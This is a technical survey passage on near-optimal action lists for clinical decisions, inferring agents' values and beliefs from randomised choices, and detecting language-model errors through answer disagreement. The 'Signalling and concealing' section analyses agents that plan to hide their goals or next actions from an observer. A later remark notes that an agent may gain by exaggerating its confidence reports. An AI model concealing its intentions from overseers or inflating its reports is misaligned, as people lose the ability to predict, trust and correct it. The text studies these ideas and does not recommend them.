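An integer program finds the largest policy exactly. Let $x(s,a)$ be 1 if the policy lists action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The program maximises the sum of all the $x(s,a)$, using the values $V(s)$ only to break ties, subject to

$$V(s) \ge (1-\epsilon)V^*(s), \qquad \sum_a x(s,a) \ge 1,$$

$$V(s) \le r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s') + V_{\max}\,\big(1-x(s,a)\big).$$

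The last constraint keeps $V(s)$ at or below the worst-case value of every listed action. It has no effect for an unlisted action, because $V_{\max}$, the highest possible return, makes the right-hand side large enough to allow any value.

The alternative is a tree search. It adds one action to the conservative policy, recomputes the worst-case value, and keeps adding actions as long as the guarantee holds. Adding actions can never raise that value, so if a policy violates the guarantee, every policy that contains it does too, and the search can skip them. Both this search and the integer program can take exponential time. On random MDPs, the search time grew more slowly with the number of state-action pairs than the integer program's, but it rose with the tolerance because more additions were acceptable. If the process never returns to an earlier state, the search needs to try only the best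 unlisted action in each state.

Milani Fard and Pineau suspected that the problem was NP-complete. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) proved that a closely related problem is NP-hard. In that version, each removed action carries a penalty, and the guarantee applies only from the starting state. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. The two-stage example has the same structure, because the tolerance allows a total loss of 1 and the lesser options use 0.8 and 0.4 of it.

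Dräger and colleagues also show that drawing the list at random can allow more choice. In the example, the list could always include 9.6 at the second stage and include 9.2 at the first stage with probability 0.75. The worst expected total is then $19.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 19$, and the person sees 3.75 options on average instead of 3. As in the fuel-budget problem, randomising helps because the requirement limits only an expected value. Someone who receives the longer list and takes both lesser options gets only 18.8.

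### Treatment lists for depression and sepsis

Milani Fard and Pineau applied their search to data from STAR*D, a randomised trial in which more than 4,000 patients with depression went through up to four steps of treatment. Their model describes a patient by treatment step and by which of four ranges the symptom score falls in. It has 19 treatments and 304 state-action pairs, and gives a reward of 1 for remission. The search could solve this model, which was too large for the integer program. The table shows how many treatments the search listed at the second step.

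| Symptom score | Tolerance 0 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 to 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 to 27 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Search time (seconds) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 118.7 |

For patients with the mildest symptoms, the list contains only cognitive therapy until the tolerance reaches 0.015, when sertraline is added. Bupropion and a combination of citalopram and buspirone are added at 0.02. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest that a doctor could consult the whole table and use a higher tolerance when relying more on their own judgement.

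These tolerances are much smaller than the sampling error in the data. If the best plan gives a 50% chance of remission, a tolerance of 0.02 allows a loss of one percentage point. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error of such a rate is five percentage points. The model does not account for this error, so treatments on the same list may actually differ by far more than the tolerance.

In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) wanted to learn the lists from records without first building a model of the transitions. Their rule lists an action if $Q^\Pi(s,a) \ge (1-\epsilon)V^*(s)$, where $Q^\Pi(s,a)$ is the action's actual worst-case value under the later lists instead of the guaranteed minimum. In the two-stage task, this rule would accept 9.4 at the first stage, which the conservative rule rejects. It still settles the later lists first, so it would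 keep 9.6 at the second stage even if dropping 9.6 made room for two options at the first.

They prove that the rule gives a unique answer if rewards are non-negative and the process never returns to an earlier state. Otherwise there may be no answer. In the waiting example, if the list leaves out waiting, then waiting once is worth 9.9 and belongs on the list. If the list includes waiting, it may go on forever, so it is worth 0 and does not belong. In tests on small problems with loops, the lists usually converged when the tolerance was small and the discount factor was not too close to 1.

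Their main application used the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the policy listed combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), out of 25 possible. With a tolerance of 5%, half of the 750 health states had more than one action on the list. Survival earned 100 and death −100. To estimate the value of the lists, Tang and colleagues spread 99% of the probability over the listed actions. The value was 84.3 with one estimator, compared with 91.6 for the single best actions, and 89.7 with another, compared with 92.2. The actual treatment decisions averaged 73.1. The drop with the first estimator is 8%, more than the tolerance, but such estimates are noisy.

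Tang and colleagues set the tolerance as a percentage of the value because they argue that a fixed margin acceptable for a healthy patient could be devastating for a sick one. But the effect of a percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Survival scores 100 and death scores −100. Ignoring discounting, a patient with a 90% chance of survival therefore has a value of 80, and a 5% tolerance allows a loss of two percentage points in survival. At a 60% chance, the value is 20 and the allowed loss is half a percentage point. If death scored 0, the allowed losses would be 4.5 and 3 points. Tang and colleagues found longer lists of near-optimal actions for healthier patients and suggest that treatment matters less when a patient is stable. The wider margin for healthier patients could also explain part of the difference.

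Some lists include very high doses of both treatments as well as no treatment. Tang and colleagues, who include a critical-care physician, suggest that these patients may be so ill that the outcome is similar either way. The data may also be too sparse to distinguish the options. A treatment was eligible in a state if it appeared there at least five times, and if the true survival rate is 90%, an estimate from five outcomes has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

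### Nearly equal, or impossible to tell apart

Several actions may be worth listing because they are nearly equal in value or because the data don't show which is best. If treatment A succeeds 60% of the time and B 59%, and both rates are known precisely, listing both lowers the patient's chance of success by at most one percentage point. If the estimates are instead 60% and 50%, and each could be off by ten points, B could be ten points better than A or thirty points worse.

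A longer list is better when the actions are nearly equal, because the person has more choice and loses little by picking any of them. When the data cannot show which action is best, a shorter list is better, provided it still includes the best one. More data would shorten this second list, but nearly equal actions would stay nearly equal. A person can safely choose between nearly equal treatments by side effects or price, but needs some knowledge of which works better when their value is uncertain.

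Milani Fard and Pineau distinguish the two cases but solve only the first. For the second, they suggest choosing lists that minimise the probability that an unlisted action is better than a listed one, and leave the problem to future work.

Trials that randomise patients at several successive stages can yield a set of treatment plans from which doctor and patient may choose. *Power Analysis in a SMART Design* (2018) describes how to find this set using "multiple comparisons with the best", which compares each plan with the best one and drops those that are significantly worse. With four plans this takes three comparisons, rather than the six needed to compare every pair. According to *Adjusting for Partial Compliance in SMARTs* (2020), the method controls the chance of dropping the plan that is truly best. *A joint longitudinal-survival framework for dynamic treatment regimen evaluation*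 (2026) applies it to survival times.

Listing whole plans also removes the conflict between stages. A set can contain "9.2, then 10" and "10, then 9.6" without allowing "9.2, then 9.6". But a small trial may fail to rule out a plan that is much worse. *Adjusting for Partial Compliance in SMARTs* recommends considering side effects when choosing from the set, which is safe only if the remaining plans really have similar benefits.

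For single decisions, *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) starts with a confidence interval for each treatment's average outcome, given the patient's characteristics. It then lists every treatment whose upper bound is at least the highest lower bound. If the intervals are 55–65% for A, 50–60% for B and 35–50% for C, the highest lower bound is 55%, so the list contains A and B. If the intervals are valid, the list includes a best treatment with at least the chosen probability, such as 90%.

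Valid intervals are hard to obtain, so Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also adapt conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to decide how long a list must be to include the right answer often enough. But nobody observes which treatment would have been best for a past patient, so it has to be estimated by another algorithm, whose mistakes can make the lists too short. They therefore replace some of these estimates with randomly chosen treatments, which lengthens the lists. They prove that with enough randomness the lists include the best treatment often enough, but the amount needed depends on quantities that cannot be determined from the data.

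Including a best treatment is a weak requirement, since a list of every treatment meets it. In a simulation with four treatments, two of which were equally good for half the patients, confidence intervals from a linear model produced lists that averaged 1.62 treatments and included a best one 97% of the time. Lists based on random forest intervals always included a best treatment but averaged 2.64 treatments. The conformal method also always included one when it relied on a poor guessing algorithm, but only by listing an average of 3.45 of the four treatments.

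How useful a list is depends on who chooses from it. If treatment A succeeds 60% of the time and treatment B 52%, an expert who recognises the better treatment achieves 60%, someone who picks at random achieves 56%, and someone who always picks the worse treatment achieves 52%. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues estimate the value for a random chooser and for one who follows past prescribing habits. The random chooser's value is a lower bound as long as real doctors do better than chance. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) makes a similar comparison for labelling tasks. An expert who can verify the right label is correct whenever the list includes it, but a random guesser is less likely to pick it from a longer list.

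Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues analysed records of 18,538 fertility-treatment cycles with six possible hormone doses, and listed several doses for most patients. As they reduced the added randomness, high doses dropped out of the lists and middle ones remained, which agrees with recent clinical evidence for lower doses. They also analysed 32,480 trauma records, where the decision was whether to give a massive transfusion. All the methods had estimated results close to those of the clinicians, and the one they selected left the decision open for 15% of test patients. Doctors did not choose from the lists in either application.

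A related line of work lists possible outcomes instead of actions. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) points out that the standard theory assumes the action does not affect the outcome, which is false for most treatments. It develops prediction sets for decisions where the action does affect the outcome.

### Do people choose better from a list?

Milani Fard and Pineau tested their lists on people playing a web game. Players had ten clicks to visit as many pages containing a target word as they could, in an edition of Wikipedia for schools. After each click on a word, the game searched for that word together with a keyword from the current page and opened one of the top eight results at random. The researchers modelled the game as an MDP with 20 page topics as states and 20 groups of keywords as actions, and estimated the transitions and rewards from 200,000 random moves.

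The computer player clicked a random keyword from the best group. Some people played without hints, while others saw the keywords from a set-valued policy with a tolerance of 0.1 highlighted and were free to ignore them. The table gives the average number of pages found with the target word. The p-values compare people with and without hints.

| Target word | Computer | Human | Human with hints | p-value |
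| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

Hints raised the score by 15% to 36% for three of the words, but the difference was not significant for "animal". The computer did much worse than people on that word, so the model's hints could help them less.

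The evidence is moderate. Each group had between 67 and 123 players, and three other target words had too few players to report. A standard correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125, which only the result for "marriage" meets. No group saw only the single best action, so the study shows that hints from the model can help, but not that a longer list helps more than a single recommendation does.

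In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in which people had to choose from the list. In their game, a fire spreads across a grid of 100 forest tiles, and at each step the player puts out one burning tile. A trained AI agent scores the burning tiles from 0 to 1, and the player can select only those within $\epsilon$ of the top score. The player chooses freely when $\epsilon = 1$ and almost always has to follow the agent when $\epsilon = 0$. If the designers find the best $\epsilon$, the average result should therefore be at least as good as what either the person or the agent would achieve alone.

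To find it, Straitouri and colleagues add a small random amount to the scores of all tiles except the top one. The probability of each list and the average result then change smoothly with $\epsilon$, so a search algorithm can test the middle of a range of tolerances and discard the whole range if the result is poor enough.

In 16,000 games played by 1,600 people, the best tolerance was around 0.1. At that tolerance, players did 29.65% better than people without help and 2.31% better than the agent alone. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so they lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than people without help. Most of this gain comes from the agent, which was far better than unaided players. The 2.31% gain over the agent is statistically significant, but it may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the best tolerance using the same games.

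Straitouri and colleagues build their lists by applying a threshold to the agent's scores. Tang and colleagues criticise this method because it gives no worst-case guarantee. Instead of such a guarantee, Straitouri and colleagues rely on measurements of how people choose. This works if future users choose like the participants, but it does not protect against someone who repeatedly picks the worst permitted action.

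Straitouri and colleagues restrict the choice to a list of actions so that people do not have to judge when to trust the agent. But a player who notices something the agent has missed cannot act on it if the right action is not on the list. They also say that high-stakes uses would require further work on safety and fairness, and that a single toy game may not represent real tasks.

Both experiments scored people on the same reward the computer was trying to maximise. The gains therefore came from people's knowledge of how to do the task. Neither experiment tested the original reason for offering doctors a list, which was to let them weigh side effects and patients' wishes that the reward leaves out.

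## What observers can infer from randomised behaviour

Someone who only watches an agent act has to infer from its choices which options it rates highly, whereas a list of acceptable actions shows this directly. If the agent always takes the same action, the observer learns which action it ranks first, but not whether the next best is almost as good or disastrous. If the agent varies its choices, their frequencies can reveal more, but only to an observer who knows why it randomises.

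### Reading values from frequencies

An agent with an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)$. Comparing two actions and taking logarithms gives

$$Q(a) - Q(b) = \alpha \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}.$$

In the earlier example, where action A is worth 1 more than action B and $\alpha = 1$, the agent picks A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1, so an observer who knows $\alpha$ and both probabilities can calculate exactly how much more A is worth than B.

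In practice, the observer has to estimate the probabilities by counting choices. After 100 choices, the standard error of the observed frequency is $\sqrt{0.73 \times 0.27/100}$, or about 4 percentage points, which gives an error of about 0.23 in the estimated gap. Compared with always choosing A, the agent loses 0.27 a step, or 27 over these 100 choices.

Less randomness can make the gap easier to estimate. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent picks B only 12% of the time and loses 12 over the 100 choices, and the error in the estimated gap falls to 0.15 because the frequencies respond more strongly to differences in value. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent almost never picks B, so an observer learns little more from 100 choices than that A ranks above B. An observer who doesn't know $\alpha$ learns only the ratio of the gap to $\alpha$. A frequency of 73% fits a gap of 1 with $\alpha = 1$ and a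 gap of 0.01 with $\alpha = 0.01$ equally well, and in the second case the agent may be almost indifferent.

The formula also requires randomness that depends on the values. An "epsilon-greedy" agent usually takes the best action but, with a fixed probability, chooses uniformly at random. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such an agent reveals only its top action, just as a deterministic one does. With two actions and a probability of 0.1, it picks the better action 95% of the time, whether the gap in value is 0.01 or 100.

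### Inferring a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. If the observer assumes only that the behaviour is optimal, the problem has no unique answer. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method of 2008 chooses among the possible explanations by assuming that behaviour is random in a particular way. It describes each trajectory $\tau$ (a sequence of states and actions) by a list of features $\phi(\tau)$, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot \phi(\tau)$. Many distributions over trajectories match the expert's average features. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which has the form

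$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau))}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this amounts to choosing the weights under which the expert's behaviour is most likely. If a commuter takes the faster of two routes 73% of the time, and the other takes ten minutes longer but is otherwise identical, the weight on each minute is −0.1.

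The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that this form is valid only if the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, the formula would treat lucky outcomes as if the agent had chosen them, so researchers instead assume that the agent maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus at each step. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) treats this version together with dynamic discrete choice models, which economists use to estimate people's preferences from their decisions.

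Small differences between these models can reverse an observer's conclusion. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) explains that a Boltzmann policy's action probabilities are exponential in the ordinary Q-values, while a maximum-entropy policy's also depend on future entropy bonuses. In the earlier example of two routes, the maximum-entropy agent took the lower-reward route 55% of the time because of a later bonus. An observer who assumed a Boltzmann policy would conclude that this route's reward was 0.19 higher than the other's, when it was 0.5 lower.

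Even with the right model, choice frequencies reveal differences in Q-values, which combine the immediate reward with everything that follows. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that would produce a given maximum-entropy policy:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + f(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s').$$

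Here $f$ can be any function of the state. The terms containing $f$ move reward between the present and the future without changing the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the same ambiguity exists in much more general state and action spaces.

More varied observations can remove most of the ambiguity about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching agents with the same reward but two different discount factors, or by watching in sufficiently different environments. For example, suppose A pays $x$ now and $y$ one step later, while B pays nothing. With $\alpha = 1$, the log ratio of the probabilities of choosing A and B is $x + \gamma y$. If an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ picks A 73% of the time and one with $\gamma = 0.9$ picks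 it 80% of the time, then $x + 0.5y = 1$ and $x + 0.9y = 1.4$, so $x = 0.5$ and $y = 1$. Observing only one of these agents would not determine $x$ and $y$ separately.

### When frequencies equal beliefs

In Thompson sampling, a well-known 1933 method for learning which of several actions is best, an agent's choice probabilities match its beliefs. At each step, the agent draws one possible version of the world from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that version. It therefore plays each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) explains. For example, an agent that gives A a 70% chance of being best plays A with probability 0.7.

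Thompson sampling randomises so that the agent tries actions that may turn out to be best, and the randomness fades as evidence accumulates. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents it as an approximation to a fully Bayesian solution that is too hard to compute. That solution can be deterministic, because the agent remembers everything it has seen. The randomness in Thompson sampling is therefore a computational convenience, and isn't evidence that uncertainty requires randomisation.

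These frequencies show how likely each action is to be best, but not how much better it is than the others. If the rewards of A and B are known to be 1 and 0.99, Thompson sampling never chooses B, whereas an exponential policy with $\alpha = 1$ chooses it almost half the time.

The agent's beliefs also change whenever it sees a reward, so a run of 100 steps contains one draw from each of 100 successive beliefs. If the agent starts undecided and soon discovers that A is better, it might play A 90 times without ever believing that A had a 90% chance of being best. To measure the belief at one moment, the observer would need many copies of the agent with the same history. This is rarely possible with a person or a robot, but easy with a language model.

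### One frequency, many causes

An observer who sees an agent choose A 73% of the time, but doesn't know how the agent works, cannot tell whether it is uncertain. The table describes five agents that all choose A this often, and shows how often each would choose A after two possible interventions.

| Agent | All rewards double | Agent learns the true rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy bonus with $\alpha = 1$; knows A is worth 1 more | 88% | 73% |
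| Thompson sampling; believes A is best with probability 0.73 | 73% | 0% or 100% |
| Maximin; A pays 1 in scenario 1 only, B pays 2.7 in scenario 2 only | 73% | 0% or 100% |
| Knows A is best, but a fault replaces 54% of its choices with a coin toss | 73% | 73% |
| Knows A is best, but has enough fuel for A on only 73% of steps | 73% | 73% |

An experimenter can run tests that are unavailable to an observer who can only watch. Doubling the rewards identifies the agent with the entropy bonus. Revealing the true rewards identifies the Thompson and maximin agents, the only two that are uncertain about them. To distinguish those two, the experimenter could raise A's payoff in scenario 1 from 1 to 2. The Thompson agent would still play A 73% of the time, while the maximin agent would reduce this to 57%.

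Even when an agent randomises because it is uncertain, an observer can't tell how uncertain it is from how often it chooses each action without knowing its objective. In the original two-scenario example, an agent with the same uncertainty would choose A a third of the time under maximin and two thirds of the time under minimax regret. In the example with two attempts, the best policy chose one of the answers only 3% of the time, although that answer had a 20% chance of being right. Consistent behaviour isn't evidence of certainty, because an agent with one attempt that maximises its expected reward would always choose the most likely answer, whether it was 51% or 99% sure.

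According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the observed policy is optimal, Boltzmann or maximum-entropy. An agent that hedges fits none of these. An observer who applied the exponential formula with $\alpha = 1$ to the maximin agent that plays A a third of the time would conclude that B is worth 0.69 more than A, although the agent has no fixed estimate of either value.

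### Signalling and concealing on purpose

An agent that knows someone is watching can choose actions based on what they reveal. Miura and Zilberstein's observer-aware MDP models this. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes the model as an MDP with a set of types, such as the agent's possible goals, and a rule that gives the observer's belief about the type after any history. The agent's reward depends on this belief. Usually, the observer expects an exponential policy for each type and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

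Suppose a robot is heading for either a left or a right exit, and the observer thinks both equally likely. Going straight is worth 1 for either goal, turning early towards the goal is worth 0.9, and turning away from it is worth 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the observer expects a robot heading for the left exit to go straight 51% of the time, turn left 42% of the time and turn right 7% of the time. The observer's belief in the left exit rises from 50% to 86% if the robot turns left, and stays at 50% if it goes straight.

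A robot that wants to reveal its goal therefore turns left, which reduces its reward by 0.1. Researchers call this behaviour legible. Going straight is more predictable, because the observer most expects it, and it also hides the goal completely. The robot can reveal its goal, act predictably or hide its goal without randomising.

Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2023) study predictability in detail in *Comment rendre des comportements plus prédictibles*. In one version, the agent's penalty for each action is the probability that the observer would have guessed a different one, so the total penalty is the expected number of wrong guesses. Suppose a short route has three steps, each with two equally good actions, and a longer route has four steps, on each of which the observer guesses right 95% of the time. The observer expects the agent to take the short route with probability 0.7. Including the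 guess about the route, the expected number of wrong guesses is $0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8$ on the short route and $0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9$ on the long one, so a predictable agent takes the long route.

Lepers and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for being in states where the observer was confident about the agent's next action. This worked badly because the agent could stay near such states without doing what the observer predicted.

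In their model, the observer's guess depends only on the current state, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP and some deterministic policy is optimal. In the general observer-aware model, the observer's belief may depend on the whole history, so an optimal deterministic policy may need memory. As long as the observer's rule is fixed, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any randomised one. Randomising can help if the observer adapts its interpretation to the agent's policy, as in a game. No formal result in this framework or in inverse reinforcement learning shows that randomising is the best signal of uncertainty.

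Randomness has a clearer role in concealment. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treats revealing and concealing as the same kind of problem, in which the agent plans actions to lead the observer to a desired belief. An agent can hide its goal without randomising if it would take the same action for every possible goal, as with the robot that goes straight. Hiding its next action is harder without randomising. A guard who can watch only one of two doors never catches a thief who can predict which one, but catches the thief half the time by choosing with a fair coin toss. The guard may behave as randomly as possible even when certain about everything that matters.

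In *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018) look for policies that achieve a task while giving an observer as little information as possible about how the agent moves between states. They measure this by Fisher information, which describes how precisely data can determine an unknown number. When an agent chooses between two actions, each observed choice carries $1/(p(1-p))$ units of Fisher information about the probability $p$ of the first action, which is lowest at $p = 1/2$. After 100 choices, the observer's standard error is 5 percentage points if the agent picks each action with equal probability, and 3 if it picks the first action 90% of the time. For one class of MDPs, Karabag and colleagues show that the observer's estimation error is inversely proportional to the expected total information.

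### Stating confidence, asking and deferring

An agent that can communicate has better ways to reveal uncertainty than randomising its choices. Suppose it believes that A is right with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It can report these probabilities and still choose A every time, so it is right 70% of the time. If it instead reveals its belief by choosing A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, its accuracy falls to 58%. Over 100 decisions, it makes 12 fewer correct choices on average, and the observer's estimate of its belief still has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

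A designer can also reward accurate reports. Suppose the agent reports a probability $q$ that A is right and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if A is right and 0 otherwise. Its expected penalty is

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2,$$

which is lowest at exactly $q = 0.7$. The best report is deterministic, and it reveals the whole belief. This argument assumes that the agent cares only about the penalty. If people act on its reports, it may gain by exaggerating.

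Asking for help and deferring to someone else can improve the decision as well as reveal doubt. If asking reduces the reward by 0.1 and always brings the right answer, it is worth 0.9, compared with 0.7 for choosing A. Deferring to a person who is right 80% of the time is worth 0.8. However, an observer learns less about the agent's belief from a question than from a stated probability. The agent in this example should ask whenever its confidence is below 90%, so a question shows only that its confidence is below that threshold. Whether the agent asks also depends on how much the answer would improve its decision. If both options were almost equally good, it would have no reason to ask, even if it had no idea which was better.

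### What random choices reveal about the world

An observer can also learn about the environment from randomised behaviour, even if it reveals nothing about the agent. If an agent always chooses action A in a given situation, its records contain no evidence about action B. If it sometimes chooses B, an analyst can use its records to estimate how well a different policy would have done, which is called off-policy evaluation.

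The simplest method, inverse-propensity weighting, gives more weight to rarely chosen actions. Suppose the agent chose actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with known probabilities $\pi(a_i)$ and received rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The estimated value of a new policy $\pi'$ is

$$\hat V(\pi') = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi'(a_i)}{\pi(a_i)}\,r_i.$$

The weighted estimate is correct on average, because the agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the weight $\pi'(a)/\pi(a)$ replaces that probability with $\pi'(a)$. The method fails if the new policy $\pi'$ uses an action that the old policy $\pi$ never took.

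Suppose an agent chose A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27, and 100 records include 19 successes with B. Each of these counts as $1/0.27 \approx 3.7$ successes, so the estimated success rate of "always B" is $19 \times 3.7/100$, or about 70%. If the true rate is 70%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. If the agent had chosen B only 1% of the time, the same precision would take roughly 3,300 records.

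Long sequences are much harder to evaluate because the analyst has to multiply the weights of all the steps. With the same probabilities, an agent chooses B ten times in a row only about once in 490,000 attempts. Ordinary records may therefore contain no example of the policy that the analyst wants to test.

A deterministic agent that alternates between A and B would also supply data on both, but a coin flip has the advantage of being independent of everything the records leave out. If a doctor gives treatment B mainly to sicker patients, and the records don't show how sick they were, B will look worse than it is. Alternating treatments can cause a similar problem if morning patients are sicker than afternoon patients and the schedule gives B in the mornings. When a coin of known probability decides, the two groups differ only by chance before treatment. Clinical trials assign patients at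 random for the same reason.

### Do repeated answers from a language model reveal its errors?

Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so an observer can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers differ. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this to test for errors. They sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. This semantic entropy is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning and 1.03 if they form groups of five, three and two.

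Farquhar and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.79 and entropy calculated from the exact wording 0.69. They warned that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, as when it has learned a common misconception.

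Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied those errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning as the model's main answer. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The definition almost guarantees the low score, because errors that never vary cannot have high entropy. More importantly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but at least as many self-consistent ones, so the test misses a larger share of their mistakes.

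A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's errors were self-consistent. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of both the answering model and a second model, and it found more of these errors than a detector that used only the answering model's activity.

High agreement can also mislead on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples per question in each run. The correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Students collected the data without recording the exact model versions, but Ding found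 the same overconfidence in a smaller test with a known version.

### How reinforcement learning changes the spread

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. This training does not reward a model for varying its answers to match its uncertainty. A model that maximises reward always gives the most likely answer, so repeated sampling no longer reveals its uncertainty, even when that answer has a 40% chance of being wrong.

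In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models on mathematics problems before and after such training, with 32 answers per problem. Accuracy rose and the entropy of the final answers fell in every comparison. The table gives averages for two of the trained models.

| Trained model | Accuracy | Entropy of final answers | Entropy per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL | 54.5% → 65.4% | 1.30 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
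| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 1.61 → 0.61 | 0.18 → 0.29 |

Both models began choosing tokens more randomly, while their final answers became more alike. An observer who measured randomness token by token would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who compared answers.

A model that is right more often should also give the same answer more often, so its entropy can fall without any loss of information about errors. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) argues that total entropy cannot show whether training has removed errors, redundant wording or useful alternative solutions. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), most of the fall in entropy came from examples with high rewards. *BODHI* (2026) found that RLVR reduced variety in the meaning of continuations as well as in their style.

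Judging whether disagreement still exposes errors requires looking at the wrong answers separately. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) does this for two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. For each problem, it calculates the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same. Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons. With the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on graduate-level science questions. The increase remained when the comparison included only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

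Reasoning also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half of eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Taking the most common of eight answers still helped, and on the mathematics set it removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning. The model's weights stayed the same, so this experiment isolates the effect of reasoning, not of reinforcement learning.

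In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a Llama model through successive stages of training. The share of questions it answered wrongly with an average token probability of at least 0.95 rose from 0.28% in the base model to 1.16% after training on example answers, 2.79% after training on preferences and 3.83% after RLVR. They also report that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on models trained to follow instructions.

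The second result should be treated with caution. Farquhar and colleagues had measured 0.79 on models of the latter kind, and the new test seems to have consisted mostly of errors already selected for high confidence. Huang and colleagues also report inconsistent accuracy figures. On the same questions, instruction training lowered accuracy in their main results but raised it in their appendix.

Other evidence shows that uncertainty still tracks error in some models. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and found an average entropy of 1.57 when the model was wrong and 0.84 when it was right. The entropy came from the model's probabilities in a single pass, so an observer who saw only one answer could not have calculated it.

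Training can also make disagreement more informative. In a pilot test for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) found that a Llama model repeated about 12% of its false answers identically in all ten samples. They then trained models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.73 to 0.81, and a second stage of training raised it to 0.84. Ordinary training on single answers reached 0.80, so the variety accounts for only part of the gain. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) targets the problem directly by adding a reward during reinforcement learning for agreement between answers that matches their accuracy.

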